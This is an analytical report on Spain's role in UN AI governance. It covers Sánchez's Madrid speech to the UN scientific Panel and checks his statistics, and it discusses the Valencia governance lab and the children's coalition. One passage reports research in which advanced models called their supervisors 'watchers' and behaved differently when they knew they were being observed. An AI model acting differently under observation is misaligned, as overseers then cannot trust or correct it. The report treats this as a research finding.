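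A textual comparison cannot rule out subtler effects, such as a softened paragraph or a topic that moved up the list after an informal conversation, and outsiders cannot check for these without the drafts. The available evidence suggests that the Madrid meeting changed how the Panel worked, through the editorial group and the sign-off procedure. There is no sign that it affected the Panel's findings.

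### Román Orús and Multiverse Computing

Spain has a more direct connection to the Panel through Román Orús. His company, Multiverse Computing, is based in San Sebastián and compresses AI models so that they run on less hardware. Its customers include organisations that want to use AI without depending entirely on large American cloud providers.

The Spanish state owns part of Multiverse. In 2025 SETT, a public investment company attached to Óscar López's ministry, put about €67 million into the company as part of a €189 million funding round. The ministry therefore had a financial interest in Multiverse when López's department celebrated Orús's appointment in February 2026 as a sign of Spain's leadership in AI governance.

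Some of the Panel's subjects are relevant to Multiverse's business. The July report describes a growing market for "sovereign" AI infrastructure, meaning computing capacity that a country controls itself. It also explains the advantages of open-weight models, which users can download, adapt and run on their own machines, so sensitive data stays in the country and the developer cannot withdraw access. Multiverse sells smaller models, so it benefits when governments take these points seriously.

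This does not mean that Orús wrote these passages or slanted them in his company's favour. Ressa said that the drafting was collective and that any member could challenge the wording. The Panel balanced the case for open-weight models with a warning that users can remove their safeguards and that developers cannot then intervene, so the text does not read as promotion. Multiverse is also far from the largest company with an employee on the Panel.

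The case is unusual because a government is a shareholder in a member's company, which combines two kinds of interest that the Panel's rules treat separately. Members serve in a personal capacity, which is meant to prevent government influence, and disclose their financial and professional interests, which is meant to limit company influence. The FAQ of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presents this disclosure as a safeguard of impartiality. Since the Panel need not publish its members' declarations, outsiders cannot tell whether Orús listed SETT's investment or withdrew from any discussion. Publishing the declarations would be a simple remedy and would also protect Orús.

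### Scientific independence and a government's support

Oweke compares the Panel with the UN's climate panel in his analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. The comparison helps explain why the Panel needs governments like Spain's and why it should be careful with them. Governments do not approve the Panel's findings, so they cannot weaken them, but they are not committed to them either. Ressa told the General Assembly that Oweke had identified the Panel's central question: whether science can stay independent of both politics and the industry that builds the technology.

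Hosting is one way for a government to support such a body without influencing its findings. Spain gave the Panel a venue, its prime minister's attention and a few days of working time and, as far as anyone knows, did not ask for the right to see drafts. The Panel needs this kind of support because the United States voted against appointing its members.

The arrangement still gave Spain some advantages over other governments. At the June briefing each country had three minutes, and delegates who ran over, including those of Algeria and Morocco, had their microphones cut off. Sánchez must have spoken for more than ten minutes in Madrid. He also spoke just before the members decided on the scope of their report, while the June delegates spoke when it was nearly finished. His speech left no visible trace in the report, which is to the members' credit, but the Panel could avoid giving future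 hosts the same advantage in timing by asking them to speak at the end of the meeting.

Sánchez's remarks also put the Panel's reputation at risk. He told its members that an "oligarchy" was forming in AI and made clear that he meant American companies. He was entitled to say so, and the Panel is not responsible for its host's opinions, but officials in Washington who already distrusted the Panel could cite the occasion as evidence that it had taken sides. That matters because the Panel's safety findings will have little practical effect unless people in the United States, where most of the leading models come from, take them seriously.

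Money may be the larger problem. Bengio's appeal for more retreats shows that the Panel depends on voluntary contributions for a working method it considers essential. If only two or three governments respond, each could influence the Panel by hesitating over its next payment, without commenting on a draft. More donors giving smaller amounts would reduce this danger, as would a rule that the meetings rotate between regions, because the Panel would then depend less on any one host.

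Spain's own support is also uncertain. In New York, Sánchez said that Spain was ready to see the project through "hasta el final" (to the very end), but his successor will have no obligation to invite the Panel again. The members have to deliver their first full report by May 2027.

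## What Spain's government argued in Madrid

Sánchez opened the Madrid meeting with a longer case for international AI rules than he had made in New York or New Delhi. He first discussed who controls the technology now and closed with who should control it.

### From a few companies to the United Nations

Sánchez told the Panel's members that a handful of companies were setting the course of AI, rather than societies, parliaments, elected governments or the market. As evidence, he cited the market share of five American companies and the American share of the world's AI computing power.

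He then argued that these companies have power as well as customers, because "technology is power". He called them an oligarchy that serves only its own interests. He also said that "that silent colonialism", apparently an earlier speaker's phrase, had reached Europe too.

He used history to argue that governments should step in. The steam engine drove the industrial revolution but also brought child labour, he said, nuclear science led to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and social networks had damaged the democracies they were supposed to open up. He credited unions, scientists, parliaments and governments with any limits placed on the harm. He added that even the creators of the most powerful models do not believe market forces alone can govern them.

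He didn't name any of these creators, but the claim is fair. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026. El Plural's *OpenAI y Anthropic, sobre los riesgos de la IA ante la ONU* (2026) summed up OpenAI's and Anthropic's message as a choice between a new Renaissance and chaos. Giving that warning does not commit a company to supporting any particular rule.

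Sánchez's historical examples support his case less than he wanted. Unions and parliaments brought factories under control mostly through national laws, which supports government action but not UN action. Only his nuclear example is international, and he mistakenly said that the non-proliferation treaty had expired, when it has no end date. He probably meant New START, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons until February 2026. Its expiry weakens his case, because it suggests that international limits last only as long as the strongest powers accept them.

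He concluded that AI needs common rules and that the UN should host the debate, since every country sits there on an equal footing. He offered the EU's framework as an example of the approach. But he said that regulation would struggle to steer AI without the backing of businesses, scientists and the rest of society. He valued the Panel for "going where regulation cannot".

Sánchez wanted the companies he had just called an oligarchy to help define the standards for their own products. He had a practical reason, because governments cannot write good technical standards without people who know how the systems work. But his remedy was mild given the dangerous concentration of power he had described. He proposed no treaty, regulator or timetable, and he did not explain how to keep the companies from dominating the process.

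Sánchez closed by citing research by Apollo Research and OpenAI, which found that advanced models called the humans supervising them "watchers" and acted differently when aware of being observed. This behavior is a real problem, which the Panel raised in July, but Sánchez used the research mainly to argue that governments should not be mere "watchers".

### Checking the figures

Sánchez cited no sources, but most of his figures closely match two publications. *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025), a note for the US Federal Reserve, gives the same shares of computing power. The investment figures almost certainly come from the *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), a yearly survey of the field. The origin of his market share figure is unclear.

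| Sánchez's figure | Published figure | Does it hold? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five companies have almost 60% of the generative AI market | Source unclear | Unconfirmed |
| The United States has 74% of AI computing power | 74% | Yes, for known AI supercomputers |
| The EU has 5% | 4.8% | Yes, with the same limit |
| US private investment in AI was $286 billion in 2025 | $285.9 billion | Yes |
| That is 14 times Europe's, which implies $20.4 billion | $20.9 billion, a ratio of 13.7 | Yes |
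| It is 23 times China's, which implies $12.4 billion | $12.4 billion, a ratio of 23.0 | Yes, without Chinese state funds |
| It equals 17% of Spain's GDP, which implies $1.68 trillion | About $1.7 trillion in 2024, $1.9 trillion in 2025 | Yes for 2024; about 15% for 2025 |

The comparison with Spain's GDP is slightly off because the investment figure is for 2025. His speechwriters may have used the previous year's GDP or divided dollars by a GDP in euros, which gives nearly the same result.

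The market share is the weakest number because it depends on what counts as the generative AI market. MarketsandMarkets' *Top Generative AI Companies* listed Microsoft, Google, IBM, Nvidia and OpenAI as the top companies, which puts a chip designer in the same market as a chatbot developer. MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue* described a much narrower analysis, which covered only start-ups and so left out Google's and Microsoft's own AI sales. It also excluded start-ups that rent out Nvidia servers. Sánchez's figure of almost 60% may well be correct under some definition, but nobody can check it because he gave neither the definition nor the names of the companies.

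The computing figures are sound but cover only the AI supercomputers that researchers could identify up to July 2025, an estimated 10–20% of the world's total. Haag warned that Chinese data are unreliable, partly because China conceals how it gets around American export controls on chips. Epoch AI, the research group behind the data, gave almost the same American share for May 2025.

Estimates for Europe vary a little more. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumed a current share of roughly 5%, down from the 6–7% analysts reported for early 2025. Europe is less far behind in ordinary data centres. According to Haag, the EU had about 2,250 in 2024 and the United States had 4,049. Sánchez was right to cite supercomputers, since developers need them to train the most advanced models, but his 5% figure does not describe European computing as a whole.

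His argument was about companies, but national shares only show which country the machines are in. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which he did not cite, has more direct evidence that governments have lost ground to private firms. It found that companies' share of AI computing power doubled from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20%.

Sánchez told the Panel that the American private sector had invested $286 billion in AI, but the figure measures something slightly different. Stanford HAI counts venture capital, private equity and similar funding for AI companies in the United States. Some of that money can come from abroad, and the count excludes what companies such as Google and Microsoft spend on their own data centres.

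Seven weeks earlier, at a dinner in Barcelona, Sánchez had cited that other kind of spending, saying that five large multinationals' investment in data centres and other physical assets equalled almost half of Spain's GDP, according to La Moncloa's *Mobile World Congress Welcome Dinner* (2026). That is nearly three times the 17% he gave in Madrid, so the Madrid figure probably understates American companies' spending.

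The comparison with China, by contrast, exaggerates the difference between the two countries' efforts. The ratio of 23 is correct for private investment, but it leaves out the Chinese state's investment funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Stanford HAI therefore cautioned that private investment alone probably understates China's spending.

On the point closest to the Panel's work, Sánchez asked how much of the American investment had gone into protecting people from AI. He said he was sure the amount was "minuscule", which may be right, but he had no figure to support it.

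### Is it really an oligarchy?

A critic could accept nearly all of these numbers and still reject the word "oligarchy", because large investments do not prove that a few companies have escaped competition. There is good evidence that they have not. According to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to 2.7%, from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. If Chinese developers can get that close with a small fraction of the private funding, money gives companies less control than Sánchez suggested.

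Customers also have a choice. Harvard D3 described a survey of 323 business leaders in May 2025. Most reported using several AI products at once, typically a mix of ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Claude and Gemini. Even deals between large suppliers can increase competition. Nvidia's partnership with CoreWeave, a newer cloud company, created a rival to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. On this view, common rules could do harm because the largest companies can most easily afford to comply with them.

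Sánchez's defenders could reply that the competing companies share the same few suppliers. SOMO's *The real winners of the AI Race* found that, of the 12 most valuable generative AI start-ups, 11 use Nvidia's chips and 10 rely on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for infrastructure. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, similarly calls control over computing power the central factor that concentrates power in AI.

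The openness may not last, either. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies* summarises a study by the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, who think the market for the most advanced models may become extremely concentrated because training them takes so much computing power and data. They also expect AI companies to have growing reasons to combine with their suppliers and with the businesses that sell AI products to consumers. China's progress does not help Spain much, because Spain would still be buying from abroad if two countries dominated instead of one.

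A better reply does not assume that AI companies form an oligarchy. Companies in close competition have less reason to delay a product for more safety tests. If a model then causes serious harm, some of the victims will be people who never used it, in countries with no authority over its developer. More competition would make this problem worse. Harm to people who didn't use the product is the usual economic case for regulation, and because this harm crosses borders, it is also a case for international rules.

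Sánchez touched on this when he asked about spending on safety and when he said that AI's creators did not trust the market. But he spent most of his time, and used all of his statistics, on the concentration of power. Competition law offers a remedy for that problem, and Brussels and Washington can enforce it, but the UN cannot. His figures are therefore decent evidence for antitrust action. The case for UN rules depends on risks that cross borders, and he gave much less evidence for those.

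### The line about architecture

The best-known sentence of the speech exists in three official versions. In the Spanish transcript, *Intervención del presidente del Gobierno en la inauguración de la primera reunión* (2026), Sánchez said "queremos también compartir el diseño de su arquitectura", literally "we also want to share in the design of its architecture". The full English translation has "involved in designing its architecture", and La Moncloa's press summary, *UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), has "participate in designing". He does not call Spain an "architect" of AI governance in any of the three.

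More importantly, the summary also left out Sánchez's explanation that by "we" he meant both societies and governments. Without that explanation, the sentence reads as a statement of Spain's ambitions. In the full speech, it was a general claim that the public and its elected governments should have a say. The word "its" is also ambiguous. Grammatically it refers to the technology, but a minute earlier Sánchez had used "architecture" for the Panel and the Global Dialogue.

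La Moncloa's reading has some basis, because he next mentioned the laboratory Spain had launched with the UN and presented it as a consequence. He made the similar remark about being "leading actors" in English, in the middle of a Spanish speech. It followed a sentence about "this panel, this meeting", so he most likely meant everyone taking part.

The government made bolder claims about Spain on other occasions. A week before the meeting, La Moncloa's *Ana García Robles to head the UN's AI Governance for Humanity Lab* (2026) said Spain had "spearheaded" the UN's recent initiatives on AI governance. In New York in 2025, Sánchez called Spain one of the main drivers of digital governance worldwide. In New Delhi, he said his country wanted to be "at the forefront of this transformation". The government's claims in Madrid were modest by comparison, although Spain's own investments complicate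 Sánchez's remark that it did not want to join the AI race.

### How the message changed

Sánchez attacked technology company owners well before he took up the UN's work on AI. In January 2025 he told an audience in Madrid that democracy was not "one euro, one vote" (La Moncloa, *Democracy is neither 'one euro, one vote', nor 'one tweet, one vote'*, 2025). Crónica Económica reported that he called for a rebellion against the "tecnocasta", a clear reference to businessmen such as Elon Musk, the owner of X.

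Sánchez did not use this language at the launch of the Global Dialogue that September. In *Intervención del presidente del Gobierno, Pedro Sánchez, en el evento Diálogo Global*, Sánchez (2025) called AI unstoppable but said it could not be ungovernable. His model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which the UN had promoted in 1957 to put nuclear technology to peaceful use. He said no country had used nuclear weapons against another since then.

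That is true, but no country had done so in the twelve years before 1957 either, and fear of retaliation explains the restraint at least as well as the agency does. The comparison also makes the UN's AI bodies sound more powerful than they are. The IAEA sends inspectors to check nuclear material, while the Panel reads published research. Something like the IAEA for AI would need powers that the founding resolution does not give, and Sánchez did not ask governments for them.

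In New York he also warned that private interests or authoritarian regimes could capture AI. In the Madrid speech seven months later, he didn't mention authoritarian regimes, and he brought up China only once, as a country that American investors were outspending. This made his argument simpler, but it left out a threat he had earlier taken seriously.

In February 2026 Sánchez's tone depended on the audience. In Dubai on 3 February, he announced a ban on social media for children under sixteen (La Moncloa's *World Governments Summit 2026* (2026)). Within two days he was exchanging insults with Musk and Pavel Durov, the founder of Telegram. "Let the techno-oligarchs bark, Sancho", he said in Bilbao, adapting a line often attributed to *Don Quixote* (The Diplomat in Spain's *Sánchez responds to Musk and Durov* (2026)).

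Two weeks later, Sánchez addressed governments and technology companies in New Delhi without mentioning oligarchs. In *Intervención del presidente del Gobierno, Pedro Sánchez, en el plenario*, Sánchez (2026) listed the "extreme concentration of power" as one risk alongside misuse by malicious actors and the loss of human control. He said current safeguards fell short and called the UN Spain's "vehicle of choice" for global rules. This was a more balanced account of the dangers than the one he gave in Madrid, and in some ways a better argument for international action.

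The phrase "democratise AI" also dates from New Delhi. It appears in his office's account of the day, La Moncloa's *Technologies like AI should expand human freedom, democracy, and rights* (2026), but not in the text of his plenary speech. He may have used it elsewhere at the summit. His office connected it with keeping AI out of "the hands of a few", so it was more about control than cheaper access.

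Speaking to the mobile phone industry in Barcelona on 1 March, Sánchez again criticised the oligarchs, saying that society could not sacrifice freedom and mental health "on the altar of the technological oligarchs". He also said that the good in digital technology outweighed the bad. According to La Moncloa, he described social networks as perhaps the closest thing to a failed state. The newspaper Ara had already quoted him calling the internet a "failed state" in late 2025. He credited "María" with the phrase in Madrid, but he had not learned it from her that day, so it is poor evidence of influence in either direction.

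In Madrid, Sánchez brought the language of his domestic campaign to a UN body, and in September 2026 he made it the centre of his message. On 21 September he announced IA360, the government's twelve-month AI plan. *Sánchez pide un contrato social para la IA* (Navarro, 2026) reports that he asked for a social contract on AI and said that its regulation could not be left to "tecnoligarcas". *Sánchez pide poner límites a la IA y señala a los "tecno-oligarcas"* (Euronews, 2026) quotes him as saying that self-regulation does not work. His emphasis had changed since April, when he stressed how little regulation could do without the companies.

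The next day, a year after the speech about the nuclear agency, Sánchez was back in New York at a forum on protecting children in the age of AI, which the French president, Emmanuel Macron, had promoted. *Sánchez reclama una alianza global para una IA responsable* (Mosos Franco, 2026) reported that he called for a global alliance for responsible AI and told the "tecnoligarcas" (tech oligarchs) that children came before their business. *Un mundo digital sin reglas no es un espacio de juego* (2026) quoted him calling a digital world without rules a lawless jungle.

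The argument about children was easier to follow than the one about shares of computing power, and other leaders could support it without endorsing his views on American companies. Macron and the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, both took part in the forum.

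## The UN laboratory in Valencia and the coalition on children

Spain's bid also includes two projects that it meant to be lasting. One is a UN office in Valencia that studies how countries govern AI, and the other is a coalition of governments that want to protect children from AI's harms. Both exist, but nobody has announced funding for the office beyond 2027, and the coalition has so far produced mostly promises.

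### Three million euros for about two years

In 2025 Spain made a voluntary contribution of €3 million to ODET, the UN's digital office, which agreed to open an AI division in Valencia. According to Invest in Spain's *UN to open dedicated Valencia Artificial Intelligence division*, no country had ever contributed more "in this area". The agency did not define the area. If it meant gifts to the UN for work on AI governance, the claim is easy to believe, because ODET had only existed since January 2025 and there were probably few earlier gifts. The sum is small by other standards, since the Spanish state put about 22 times as much into Multiverse Computing in the same year.

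The division became the AI Governance for Humanity Lab (the Valencia lab), but its share of the €3 million is unclear. Spain's digital ministry describes the money as support for the UN's recent AI initiatives in general, including the Panel and the Global Dialogue. Official accounts also differ on whether Spain has paid. The English text of La Moncloa's *Óscar López urges "action now"* (2026) describes the contribution as pledged, but the Spanish original, the Ministry for Digital Transformation's *Óscar López anima a "actuar ahora"* (2026), uses "destinó" ("allocated"). Sánchez had told the UN in September 2025 that Spain had contributed the money, so "pledged" is probably a loose translation.

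Invest in Spain wrote that the new division would support work linked to the Global Digital Compact "over the next two years". La Moncloa was already calling Valencia the lab's home by 25 September 2025, so the two years probably end by September 2027. ODET opened the lab on 28 May 2026, after preparations that took at least eight months, or a third of the period. Even if the lab received the whole €3 million, it would have about €1.5 million a year, which might pay for a small staff and some workshops but not for a large research programme.

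### Who runs the lab

Formally, the UN runs the lab alone. The lab's director, Ana García Robles, works within ODET. ODET's head, Amandeep Singh Gill, is an under-secretary-general who reports to the Secretary-General. ODET's launch press release, *UN launches AI Governance for Humanity Lab in Valencia* (2026), describes Spain as supporting the lab but gives it no role in running it.

In practice the Spanish government has stayed close to the lab. It publicised García Robles's appointment on 15 April 2026, when she appeared with Óscar López at an event his ministry organised. According to the Ministry for Digital Transformation's *La española Ana García Robles dirigirá el Laboratorio de Gobernanza* (2026), she is a Spanish telecommunications engineer who spent about a decade as secretary general of the Big Data Value Association, a European public-private body that promotes AI and the data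 economy. That experience suits a lab that has to work with companies, but she also spent years promoting an industry whose conduct the lab now studies.

At the event she warned that inclusion could be "formal, but not substantive" if countries in the global South were heard but could not shape the discussion. She also said that the future of AI should not be left to a few billionaires. Sánchez made a similar point to the Panel a week later.

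That month she also met María González Veracruz, the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and Pilar Bernabé, the central government's delegate in the Valencia region. The Ministry for Digital Transformation's *Coordination meeting with the head of the UN's AI Governance Laboratory* (2026) also lists Michel Bergeron, who manages the UN's technology facilities. His presence suggests they discussed the premises, as any host government must. It would be more worrying if ministers coordinated the lab's research.

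### The launch and the first Valencia Dialogues

ODET launched the lab at an existing UN technology centre in Quart de Poblet, just outside Valencia. In his speech there, López contrasted the UN's work with "the rise of techno-fascism" and a "Palantir Manifesto", a reference to the American data company. He also presented the lab, or perhaps the Spanish measures he had just listed, as further proof of "our political agenda". The speech was risky because the UN lab needs the cooperation of governments and companies that do not share his politics.

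La Moncloa and ODET also describe the lab differently. La Moncloa presents it as a global coordinating body that will measure AI's impact and make recommendations that feed into General Assembly decisions. ODET gives it three more modest tasks: building networks, comparing countries' AI policies and developing prototypes of tools for cooperation. In a disclaimer on the lab's first papers, ODET also states that they express the views of the contributing experts and not necessarily those of the UN. ODET's account is the better guide because ODET runs the lab.

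The first Valencia Dialogues, a workshop series that the lab plans to continue, took place on 28 and 29 May. The Spanish government expected some 60 participants, including researchers, policymakers and people from industry. They met in small groups for four workshops on how companies put AI governance into practice and how different countries' rules can work together (interoperability).

Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys gave an example of the second problem at the Global Dialogue in Geneva. He said that to be "transparent", a company must make its model explainable under an ISO standard, but must supply evidence such as system logs under the EU AI Act. A company that meets one set of rules can therefore still have to start again for the other. Infosys had tried to match the rules automatically with an AI model and found it much harder than expected, because the real differences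 were two or three levels below the headings.

### What the lab has produced

García Robles had promised first results for July, and Gill presented some in Geneva on 7 July. According to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript, he said the lab had found evidence of a shift in how people govern AI. Checking a model once is no longer enough when AI agents use tools and carry out multi-step tasks, because their behaviour may change after release. Gill recommended controlled tests, staged releases and lists of risks that regulators keep up to date.

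He also presented several "pathways" for cooperation between countries. His example was connecting regulatory sandboxes, programmes in which a company tests an AI application under a regulator's supervision before releasing it widely. If two countries connected their sandboxes, they could run joint trials and share the evidence.

A month later, Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) described a report in which the lab surveys the world's fragmented AI rules and proposes shared incident reporting and crisis protocols. The lab's report is almost certainly the white paper ODET had promised member states.

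| Announced | What is known by December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Research on AI standards and risk classification | Not one of the first two subjects |
| First Valencia Dialogues | Held in May |
| First results in July | Gill presented findings in Geneva |
| White paper on countries' AI rules, with policy options | Very probably the report Chatham House described |
| Report on how companies apply AI governance | Unconfirmed |
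| Further meetings in Valencia, online and in other cities | Unconfirmed |

The last promise comes from Digital Watch's *UN launches AI Governance for Humanity Lab in Valencia*. As of late September, ODET's list of announcements, *News and Resources*, had nothing from the lab after its launch. That is weak evidence that the lab has been inactive, because ODET's *Global Cooperation on AI Governance* refers readers to the lab's separate website for its reports.

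The lab has done reasonably well to produce a substantial paper within about ten weeks of opening, but others were already working on the same problem. A Japanese government adviser told the Geneva session that Japan was comparing the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary G7 code, with the guidelines of the Southeast Asian group ASEAN, and had found far more in common than in conflict. If Ahmed is right, the most useful next step would be to compare individual requirements in much more detail. That work is slow, and the lab may lack the money or time for it.

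Costa Rica, not Spain, made the most prominent government proposal on interoperability, the lab's main subject. Costa Rica had been Spain's partner in negotiating the founding resolution, and it co-chaired the session at which Gill spoke. It proposed a "minimal viable interoperability" before the 2027 Global Dialogue. Governments would start with shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages. Chatham House took up the idea and credited Costa Rica.

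### Is a host-funded UN office independent?

Governments often pay to host UN offices, and this does not by itself give them control over the work. A donor can still have influence without giving orders, because staff who want their contracts renewed may, without anyone outside the office noticing, avoid subjects that would embarrass the only large funder.

Spain has been open about what it wants in return. When it announced García Robles's appointment, the Ministry for Digital Transformation said it hoped the lab would develop intellectual leadership "in areas where Spain has a comparative advantage". A Spanish university institute could reasonably have that aim, but a UN office should choose its subjects according to what member states need, which might include areas where Spain is weak.

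The lab's findings so far show no obvious bias towards Spain, and parts of Gill's speech went against Spanish preferences. He warned that fragmentation could force weaker states to adopt dominant frameworks that do not fit local conditions, and he rejected a single model for everyone. The EU AI Act, which Sánchez had offered in Madrid as an example of how to regulate, is one of the frameworks he could have had in mind. But this is only one speech, and the lab will face a harder test of its impartiality if it has criticism of European rules to report while it is asking Madrid for more money.

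Publishing the agreement between ODET and Spain would let outsiders see how much the lab receives, how long the funding lasts and whether Spain has a say in appointments or research. The UN already discloses who supported the travel of participants from developing countries to the Geneva meeting. Its FAQ on the Global Dialogue lists four contributors: the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and Slovakia's foreign ministry. Spain is not listed, although some of its €3 million may have served a similar purpose.

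The lab's survival is less certain than its independence. Chatham House points out that a new Secretary-General could give the Global Dialogue less priority but could not abolish it alone, because the General Assembly created it by resolution. The Valencia lab has less protection because it appears to be based only on ODET's agreement with Spain. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and the next Spanish government will have to decide in its first year or so whether to renew the funding.

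The lab may well continue in some form. It uses an existing UN site, which should keep its costs down, and a government of any party might hesitate to lose a UN office in Valencia. But ODET has not announced a second donor. Without one, the lab could keep its name and address but shrink to a few staff who organise an annual workshop.

### A coalition announced one day and launched the next

The coalition on children cost Spain much less and brought in more governments. López announced it on 6 July 2026, the first day of the Global Dialogue in Geneva, which drew delegations from 163 countries. He told the plenary that AI should be "a right for the majority, not an exclusive weapon" and that the risks would overshadow the benefits unless governments regulated it immediately. He told reporters he was proposing a group of countries that would agree, under UN auspices, on common principles for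 AI that respects children's rights, safety and development.

At that point France, Kenya and the EU supported the plan, according to La Moncloa's *Spain spearheads an international coalition to protect children* (2026). López said he hoped other countries would follow. The next day the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of Artificial Intelligence started with 17 member countries. Governments rarely sign declarations overnight, so diplomats had probably recruited most of the other 14 before he spoke.

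The founding members, as listed in La Moncloa's *Spain, together with around twenty countries and organisations, launches the International Coalition* (2026), were:

- **EU countries:** Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Estonia, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Spain
- **Other countries:** Brazil, Canada, El Salvador, Indonesia, Japan, Kenya, Morocco and South Korea
- **Organisations:** the European Commission, ODET, UNICEF, UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and the UN human rights office

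Other lists differ slightly. The French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026), dated three days after the launch, adds Malta, which may have joined late. UNICEF's *Coalition launched to advance children's rights in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists Sweden as a supporter. A Swedish representative spoke in favour of the coalition at the launch, but Sweden is not on the other lists, so it may have supported the coalition without joining.

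Accounts also differ on who led the coalition. La Moncloa wrote that Spain "spearheaded" the initiative with the support of France, Kenya and the EU. The French ministry said that France chaired the launch "alongside Spain and Kenya" and presented it as continuing France's child protection work as president of the G7. UNICEF credited France, Spain, itself and other partners jointly. Spain announced the proposal first and has a good claim to be one of the two main organisers, but only the Spanish government describes Spain as the sole leader.

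### What the members promised

The coalition takes the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child as its starting point. The members recognise that AI can help children to learn and create but can also manipulate them, direct harmful content at them and generate sexual images of them. Their three main commitments are to develop AI that is safe and respects children's rights, to exchange evidence and good practice, including the Panel's findings, and to ensure that children's views contribute significantly to the design and governance of AI that affects them.

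The third commitment is the most unusual. UN News' *New coalition puts children's rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026) explains that the founding declaration treats children as people with a right to influence how AI is built, rather than as users to protect once it has been built. Honouring this commitment could require the developer of a homework chatbot to consult pupils before release and show what it changed as a result.

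The coalition cannot make a developer do that. Most of its members are governments, while private companies develop nearly all notable AI models. Official descriptions include technology companies among the participants, but none appears among the founding members. Accounts of the launch mention no budget, deadline or penalty. The Convention binds the states that have ratified it, but the United States, where many of the leading developers are, never has. The United States, China, India, Germany, the United Kingdom and Costa Rica did not join the coalition.

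Spain has also proposed a stronger body, a permanent working group within the UN to strengthen the regulation of digital environments. Sira Rego, the minister for youth and childhood, called for it at a ministerial meeting in Turin, according to Digital Watch's *Spain calls for United Nations Action on children's digital rights*. Such a group would have been harder to create than a voluntary coalition, since other member states would have had to agree to it, but also harder to abandon.

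Still, a voluntary group can be useful if it does detailed work. Chatham House recommends small coalitions in which governments, researchers, civil society and AI laboratories agree on practical standards that others can adopt later. One of its examples is safeguards against AI-generated sexual exploitation material, which falls within this coalition's subject. The members promised to develop practical guidance, and UNICEF offered to help turn separate national efforts into common standards. That guidance will be a better measure of the coalition than the number of members, but none appears to have been published yet.

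Child protection has good prospects at the UN, partly for reasons that have little to do with Spain. On the first day in Geneva, Guterres announced an AI Child Safety Pledge, which France expects to become part of the coalition's work. The co-chairs' summary of the Global Dialogue included child protection in one of its four areas of "emerging convergence", though this was the co-chairs' own observation and no government negotiated it. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* also identifies child protection as a recurring theme.

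The coalition's members agreed to carry their work forward to the next Global Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. South Korea, a founding member, will co-chair that meeting with Saint Kitts and Nevis, giving the coalition an opportunity to get children onto the agenda. However, co-chairs have to consider all participants, and South Korea will have priorities of its own.

The Panel may be slower to help. Ressa had mentioned child safety as a possible subject for a thematic brief, but the Panel's first brief was about AI agents and the risk of losing human control over them.

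### New York in September, Madrid in November

On 22 September, Sánchez raised the subject at the forum on children and AI that Macron had promoted in New York. Mosos Franco reported that the forum took place alongside the General Assembly as the new session opened. It was therefore a meeting of leaders rather than a UN negotiation, so it could not commit the Assembly to anything. Sánchez called there for a global alliance for responsible AI, a much broader proposal than the coalition his minister had launched eleven weeks earlier, which covers only children.

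The forum gave the subject more political weight, because presidents and prime ministers spoke about it instead of ministers and ambassadors. It also brought in Anthony Albanese of Australia, which was not on any of the July lists. But France again convened the event, so it is better evidence of a Franco-Spanish partnership than of Spanish leadership.

Spain had more reason to expect to lead in Latin America. On 4 November in Madrid, Sánchez opened the Ibero-American summit, a meeting of the Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries of Latin America and Europe. *Sánchez pide una respuesta iberoamericana ante la Inteligencia Artificial* (Barrionuevo, 2026) reported that he asked for a common Ibero-American response to AI and a common voice against powers that ignore international law. The presidents of the region's two most populous countries, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil and Claudia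 Sheinbaum of Mexico, did not attend.

Sánchez lost the chance to win over the presidents of Brazil and Mexico in person when they missed the summit. Their absence doesn't show that they rejected his proposal, but a regional position on AI would carry little weight without their countries. Spain's influence in the region had already proved limited when only two Latin American countries, Brazil and El Salvador, were among the founders of the coalition on children.

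Brazil also needs Spain as a go-between less than López's September proposal for a "third digital way" suggests. According to Chatham House, Brazil's national AI plan supports 100 joint research projects with partners in Latin America and Africa. Sánchez lost the general election 25 days after he opened the summit, so another government will have to decide whether to pursue the common response he asked for.

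## Spain's AI law, supervision and investment at home

Spain's ministers usually cite their country's record when they argue that other governments should listen to them on AI. Their list includes a charter of digital rights, the EU AI Act, a supervisory agency, an AI bill, a ban on sexual deepfakes and a family of public language models. The record is strongest where Spain worked through the European Union. At home, the AI bill that the agency needed in order to issue fines lapsed in October 2026, when Sánchez called an early election.

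### A charter that no court can enforce

Sánchez presented the Charter of Digital Rights in July 2021, less than three months after the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act. The Charter's section on AI says that AI systems should be transparent and should not discriminate, and that people should be able to challenge automated decisions that affect them and ask for a human to review them.

Spain was early with these principles, but the Charter was meant to guide later legislation and isn't itself a law. In 2021, someone whose loan application an algorithm had rejected could already demand human review in many cases under the EU's data protection regulation, and the Charter added nothing a judge could apply.

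Spain's charter had more influence abroad. The EU adopted a declaration on digital rights and principles in December 2022, and the Ibero-American governments adopted a charter in March 2023. Spain promoted both texts, which cover many of the same subjects as its own. This is probably the closest other governments have come to copying a Spanish document on digital policy, although neither text is binding, and nor is Spain's charter.

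### Spain and the EU AI Act

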